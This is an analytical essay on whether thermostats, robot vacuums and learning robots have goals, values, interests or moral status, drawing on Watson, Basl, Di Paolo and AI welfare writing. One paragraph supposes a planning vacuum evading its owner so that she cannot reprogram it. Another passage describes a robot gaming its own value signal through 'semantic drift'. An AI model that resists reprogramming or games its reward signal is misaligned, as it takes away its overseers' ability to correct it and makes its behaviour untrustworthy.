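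None of the three machines protects its goals. The thermostat holds the room at 15°C after someone turns the dial down from 20°C, and the vacuum stops when its owner cancels the run. Vehicle 3c would keep driving if someone swapped its wires so that it avoided light bulbs and sought heat.

It is easier to make a machine detect failure. An engineer can add a rule to the thermostat that displays an error code if the heater has been on for two hours and the room hasn't warmed by a degree. A vacuum that can't find its dock can similarly send an alert. These machines detect failure, but the alerts are for the people who have to fix the problem. If nobody reads the error code, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat.

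Alexander also mentions that the boy would be angry if someone distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school. A commenter doubted that anger shows much about whether an aim is genuine. A machine whose only aim was to make paper clips wouldn't get upset if an exploding star destroyed some of its factories, but its aim would still be genuine. Perhaps people get angry mainly to signal to other people.

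A machine could also resist a change of goal through planning alone. Suppose a robot vacuum can predict the effects of its owner's actions and picks whichever plan covers the most floor. It predicts that it will cover 40 square metres if it keeps its program, and none if its owner reprograms it to play music. It will therefore keep out of her reach if it can. Its goal and predictions fully explain this behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that a clean floor matters to it.

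Not everyone who has values protects them from change. A student may go abroad hoping that it will change what she thinks is important. She would rather have better values than keep the ones she has, and a machine that always defended its current goal couldn't have that preference.

### Endorsing some desires over others

Gary Watson argues in *Free Agency* (1975) that people often want things they don't value at all. He imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. The urges are real, and people might even act on them, but the mother doesn't think, even for a moment, that there is anything good about drowning her child.

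Watson therefore distinguishes what motivates a person from what she judges to be worth doing. The two usually agree, but when they don't, she may act against her own values, like an addict who takes a drug he wishes he could give up.

These machines can't have such a conflict. In the vacuum, the battery check ranks above cleaning only in the sense that its command overrides the cleaning command, so the robot can't rank one thing higher and do the other. In Vehicle 3c, the wires add up the pulls of light and heat, and the vehicle moves according to the sum. Watson says we ordinarily think of animals in much this way, as having appetites and perhaps passions but no separate judgements about what is good.

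Giving a machine a second level of control wouldn't be enough to add endorsement. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that persons are set apart by their desires about which of their desires should move them. Some heating systems have a similar structure, in which the part that forecasts the bill adjusts the thermostat's target. Watson's criticism of Frankfurt applies here too. A desire about desires is still a desire, so adding one only adds another competing desire and doesn't explain why that one should count as what the person really values. Likewise, the forecasting part can overrule the thermostat, but that doesn't make the target it sets one that the whole system values.

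Watson's alternative is that a person's values come from her judgements about how to live. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this only moves the problem. If the values are rational, there should be persuasive reasons for holding them and for putting them above desires, and Watson doesn't supply the criteria. An engineer would face the same difficulty. She could store a list of priorities in the vacuum, then a second list that ranks possible lists of priorities, and then a third, but it would never be clear why the latest list should count as a judgement about what is good rather than as another set of numbers.

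Having a stake in events doesn't seem to require endorsing one's desires, however one explains endorsement. A dog probably never asks whether its desires are good ones, but it minds being hit.

### Caring how things turn out

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland, writing about language, said the problem with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that, for Haugeland, computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge it. Some of what people say makes sense only to someone who knows what guilt, shame or embarrassment is like. For instance, someone translating a story about an embarrassing incident into German has to understand why it was embarrassing.

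Haugeland's standard excludes a thermostat, which isn't embarrassed when it fails to warm the room. It also excludes a vacuum that plays a recorded apology for missing a spot, because the apology comes from whoever made the recording. But the standard, like Watson's, excludes too much, because a newborn baby has no reputation to worry about and still cares a great deal about being hungry.

John Basl (2014), in *Machines as moral patients we shouldn't care about (yet)*, offers a less demanding account. A dog hit with a sledgehammer has a painful sensation, suffers in the sense that it has an aversive attitude to what it is feeling, and may be frustrated when it tries to get up and can't. To find out which of these matters, Basl imagines a being that has the sensation but no attitude to it. He compares it to a being that can only see colours. Showing that second being a red square and then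 leaving it in the dark wouldn't wrong it, and causing the first being "pain" wouldn't harm it either, because it couldn't care. Basl concludes that what counts is having attitudes, such as liking or disliking one's experiences, and that babies have them.

People use "care" more loosely than this in everyday speech. An article from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ says that of course a robotic lawnmower doesn't care about grass, but later says that a Roomba "only cares about navigating" around the objects in a home. In the second case "cares about" just means "responds to". In that sense Vehicle 3c cares about oxygen. But it runs on a battery, so a lack of oxygen wouldn't harm it, and charging at light bulbs at full speed probably damages it more than heat would.

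Basl's condition is hard to apply because attitudes aren't visible from outside. We infer them in other people and animals from their behaviour, their bodies and their shared ancestry with us, but a machine shares no ancestry with us. Its behaviour is poor evidence too, because a programmer can make it output the words "I dislike this". Still, we know every part of a thermostat and have no reason to think that any part likes or dislikes anything.

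### Value systems in learning robots

Some roboticists have given robots a part they call a value system, an idea from the biologist Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain. In his theory, a value system is a group of nerve cells that signals when something good has happened. Natural selection has put these cells in place before birth. The animal then learns to repeat whatever produced the signal. For example, an animal learning to reach would get the signal when its hand came close to the target.

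In a simple robot version, the program changes the strength of each connection between a sensor and a motor by the rule

new strength = old strength + 0.1 × value signal × sensor activity × motor activity.

If the strength is 0.20, the sensor is at 0.5 and the motor is at 0.8, a value signal of 1 raises the strength to 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. A signal of 0 leaves it unchanged. Movements that bring the hand near the target therefore become more likely. The robot learns how to reach, but the builder has decided in advance that reaching is good.

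Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, object that a signal like this has only the meaning that somebody else assigned to it. As enactivists, they define value as the extent to which a situation affects the survival of a fragile process that sustains itself. On this definition, food is good for an animal because of how the whole animal sustains itself. If a mutation changed a built-in signal from "food is good" to "poison is good", poison would still kill the animal. A patient who takes rising doses of a drug may come to depend on an amount that would kill anyone else. The drug has then become good for him, although no part of his brain evolved to signal that it is.

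The poison example shows that a built-in signal can't make something good *for* an animal. The signal might still determine what the animal values, because creatures do value things that harm them. Di Paolo and his co-authors accept something close to this, since they deny that smoking is about survival in the way breathing is. They allow that one person can have several self-sustaining processes, which may conflict.

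Their other objection comes from a simulation in which they used artificial evolution to design a small two-wheeled robot that sought out lights and also produced a signal of how well it was doing. The signal was surprisingly accurate, given that the robot had only two light sensors, each either on or off. It rose when the left sensor was on and fell when the right one was on, which seems to have little to do with success, but it worked because of how the robot moved. The robot approached each light from the right, so the light kept passing in and out of range of the right sensor, and then the robot circled the light with only the left sensor on.

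Next, Di Paolo and colleagues used this signal as a value system and let the connections between sensors and motors change to maximise it. The robot's performance quickly got worse. Once the robot stopped moving in the old way, the signal no longer indicated success, but the robot kept learning from it. It ended up moving in a large circle that avoided the light, which kept the signal high. The researchers call this "semantic drift", because the signal's meaning changes along with the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

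This doesn't show that every value system will fail. They say a signal keeps its meaning if the builder protects it from such changes, as builders of robots with a narrow range of behaviour have done. They doubt that a living body could keep its wiring so rigid. A vacuum with a reliable dirt sensor would have the same protection. It would learn to clean well, but we still wouldn't know whether cleanliness mattered to it.

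Di Paolo and colleagues do conclude that light has a positive value for another simulated robot. Each artificial nerve cell in this robot adjusts its connections whenever its activity leaves a target range. Evolution had linked staying in this range to approaching lights. When the experimenters swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first drove away from the light, which upset the activity of its cells. The connections kept changing until the activity settled, and by then the robot was approaching lights again, although its ancestors had never experienced swapped sensors.

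A thermostat with one extra rule, which swaps its on and off commands if the room keeps moving away from the set temperature, also recovers when someone reverses the effect of its actions. Di Paolo and colleagues could reply that an engineer wrote this rule for exactly that problem, while the robot's recovery emerged from the activity of its whole network. The two machines do adapt differently. But the experimenters gave the robot's cells target ranges and counted approaching lights as success, so it is not obvious that the robot's value is any less built in.

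### The argument from goals to moral status

If a machine had values or interests of its own, people might owe it something. Philosophers call a being a *moral patient* if it has a welfare that we ought to take into account for its own sake. One argument tries to get there from goals alone. Applied to a thermostat, it runs:

1. The thermostat has a goal, such as keeping the room at 20°C.
2. If something has a goal, frustrating that goal is bad for it.
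3. If something is bad for a being, it counts morally.
4. So frustrating the thermostat's goal counts morally.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, but people disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Someone who agrees with Searle that a machine's purposes are only extensions of ours will reject the first premise. Those who accept it often have negative feedback in mind, and in that sense it is plausible. The second premise is plausible because we think of someone who wants something and doesn't get it. But if "goal" means only a state that a system corrects towards, it is unclear why missing it should be bad for the system.

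Many philosophers hold that only *sentient* beings, those that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, have interests. They can grant that the thermostat has a goal of its own and still reject the second premise. Basl reports that Peter Singer finds talk of what is good for a tree incoherent, while Joel Feinberg takes such talk to be about what is good for sentient beings. On Feinberg's view, acid would be bad for a maple because people like maples.

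Feinberg's view implies that what is bad for a weed is simply what is bad for the gardener. Basl points out that this is awkward, because gardeners value weedkiller precisely because it is bad for weeds. Basl doesn't think this objection is decisive, since the way we talk about what is bad for weeds is only a starting point.

There is also some uncertainty about what sentience requires. *The stakes of AI moral status* mentions illusionists, who think consciousness doesn't exist, or at least isn't what it seems to be. They can still agree that breaking an arm is awful. So someone can deny that a thermostat suffers without settling what consciousness is, because nothing in a thermostat does what pain does in a person with a broken arm.

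Basl argues that we may treat current machines as if they had no interests based on likes and dislikes, even if a thermostat, for example, has experiences that we know nothing about. If these machines did have likes and dislikes, we would have no idea what they were. A computer might enjoy doing what its programmers made it do, or it might hate it, and the same uncertainty would apply to toasters and corkscrews. In his view, if we can't possibly find out what we owe a machine, we have an excuse for not doing it.

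### Basl on the interests of machines

Basl wants to know what follows on the view most favourable to machines, so he considers both sentience and interests that don't depend on having a mind, which he calls *teleo interests*. A maple, for example, has parts that are there to help it survive and reproduce, since natural selection favoured its ancestors for having them. Things serve or harm the tree's teleo interests by promoting or frustrating those ends.

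People who think that trees have such interests usually deny that machines do, on the grounds that a machine's ends come from us. Basl separates two versions of this objection. The first is that machines exist only because we have a use for them. The same is true of a field of corn, yet a drought is still bad for the corn even if the farmer has abandoned it. The second is that we can't explain a machine's ends without mentioning its designer's intentions. Basl replies that a mother might shape her child's choice of career so much that nobody could explain the child's ambitions without mentioning her, but a promotion would still be good for the child. Human intentions also help explain why dogs are the way they are.

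The child is a weak comparison for a thermostat, because the child wants the promotion, wherever that wish came from. The corn is a better comparison because it wants nothing. Basl concludes that if organisms without sentience have teleo interests, machines do too. He does not argue that either has such interests, but he assumes that both do for the rest of his discussion.

It is quite hard to act against a thermostat's interests in this sense. Turning the dial down to 15°C doesn't go against them, because the thermostat's job is to hold whatever temperature the dial shows. Opening a window doesn't either, because running the heater for longer in response is part of that job. Bending the strip or cutting the wire would go against its interests. Basl notes that using a machine for its intended purpose usually serves its interests as well as ours, with exceptions such as wearing out a car's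 brakes by braking too hard.

When the interests do conflict, Basl thinks ours always take priority, as long as they are legitimate. For example, a woman who doesn't want children is entitled to have an operation that stops part of her body from working as it evolved to, because her wishes matter more than the proper functioning of her organs. He also thinks biologists would be entitled to grow a million trees and then destroy them if they could learn something important about the origins of plant life by doing so, with no bad side effects. He therefore tells readers they may recycle their computers "with impunity".

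Basl accepts all three premises, at least for the sake of argument, but denies that the conclusion has any practical importance. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* also gives some moral status to anything with a good of its own, but ranks sentient beings higher and moral agents highest.

Basl also mentions a way to reject the second premise without appealing to sentience. Some philosophers argue that "good for" has two meanings. Oil is good for a hinge in that it helps the hinge turn, but this doesn't mean the hinge has a welfare. If the same is true of a thermostat, a new battery may be good for it without making it better off.

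Basl's claim that human interests always take priority is less secure than it looks. Someone who thinks it wrong to destroy a million trees just to satisfy our curiosity will reject his example, and he admits that any thought experiment he could offer would beg the question against such a person. He also accepts that the claim doesn't cover destruction for no good reason. If someone smashed a thousand working thermostats for fun, we could object to the waste and the cold houses, among other things, so it would be hard to tell whether the thermostats themselves had been wronged.

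### Agency without sentience

A being might also have interests because of how it pursues its goals, even if it feels nothing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats consciousness and what it calls robust agency as separate routes to moral status, though it doesn't claim to know that robust agency is sufficient. Robust agency requires at least that a system pursue its goals by way of something like beliefs, desires and intentions, so correcting an error is not enough. More demanding versions require the system to reflect on those states and endorse them, which is close to Watson's requirement, or to assess them rationally.

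A thermostat has no robust agency, so someone who holds this view will reject the first premise if "goal" means the kind of goal that robust agents have, and the second premise if it means anything less. The mapping vacuum comes closer to robust agency because it plans routes towards an outcome that its program represents, but it never considers whether that outcome is worth pursuing.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), arguing that there are good reasons to think an artificial system could have wellbeing without consciousness. On one theory that allows this, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. If McCarthy's thermostat really has the goal that the room should be OK, and if having that goal is enough for a desire, then on this theory the thermostat is better off in a warm room. The easiest way to avoid this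 conclusion is to say, as McCarthy's critics did, that a goal in his sense falls well short of a desire.

A forum post, *Response to “Taking AI Welfare Seriously”*, tried to base moral patienthood on the moral importance of what a system does. A note added in November 2025 says this probably wouldn't work, because being a moral patient means that others should be concerned for the thing itself. If a thermostat fails in January and the pipes burst, we have a good reason to build better thermostats, but we owe that to the people in the house, not to the thermostat.

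The sentience and agency views agree that switching off a thermostat doesn't wrong it. They disagree about machines like the robot in Dennett's story, which looks after a sleeping woman for 400 years and takes up projects that last a century. Suppose that this robot feels nothing, and that someone dismantles it after it has spent fifty years on a project and made plans for the next fifty. If only sentient beings have interests, this may be a crime against the sleeper, but it doesn't wrong the robot. If robust agency is enough, the robot has also been wronged, because it had plans that it can no longer carry out.
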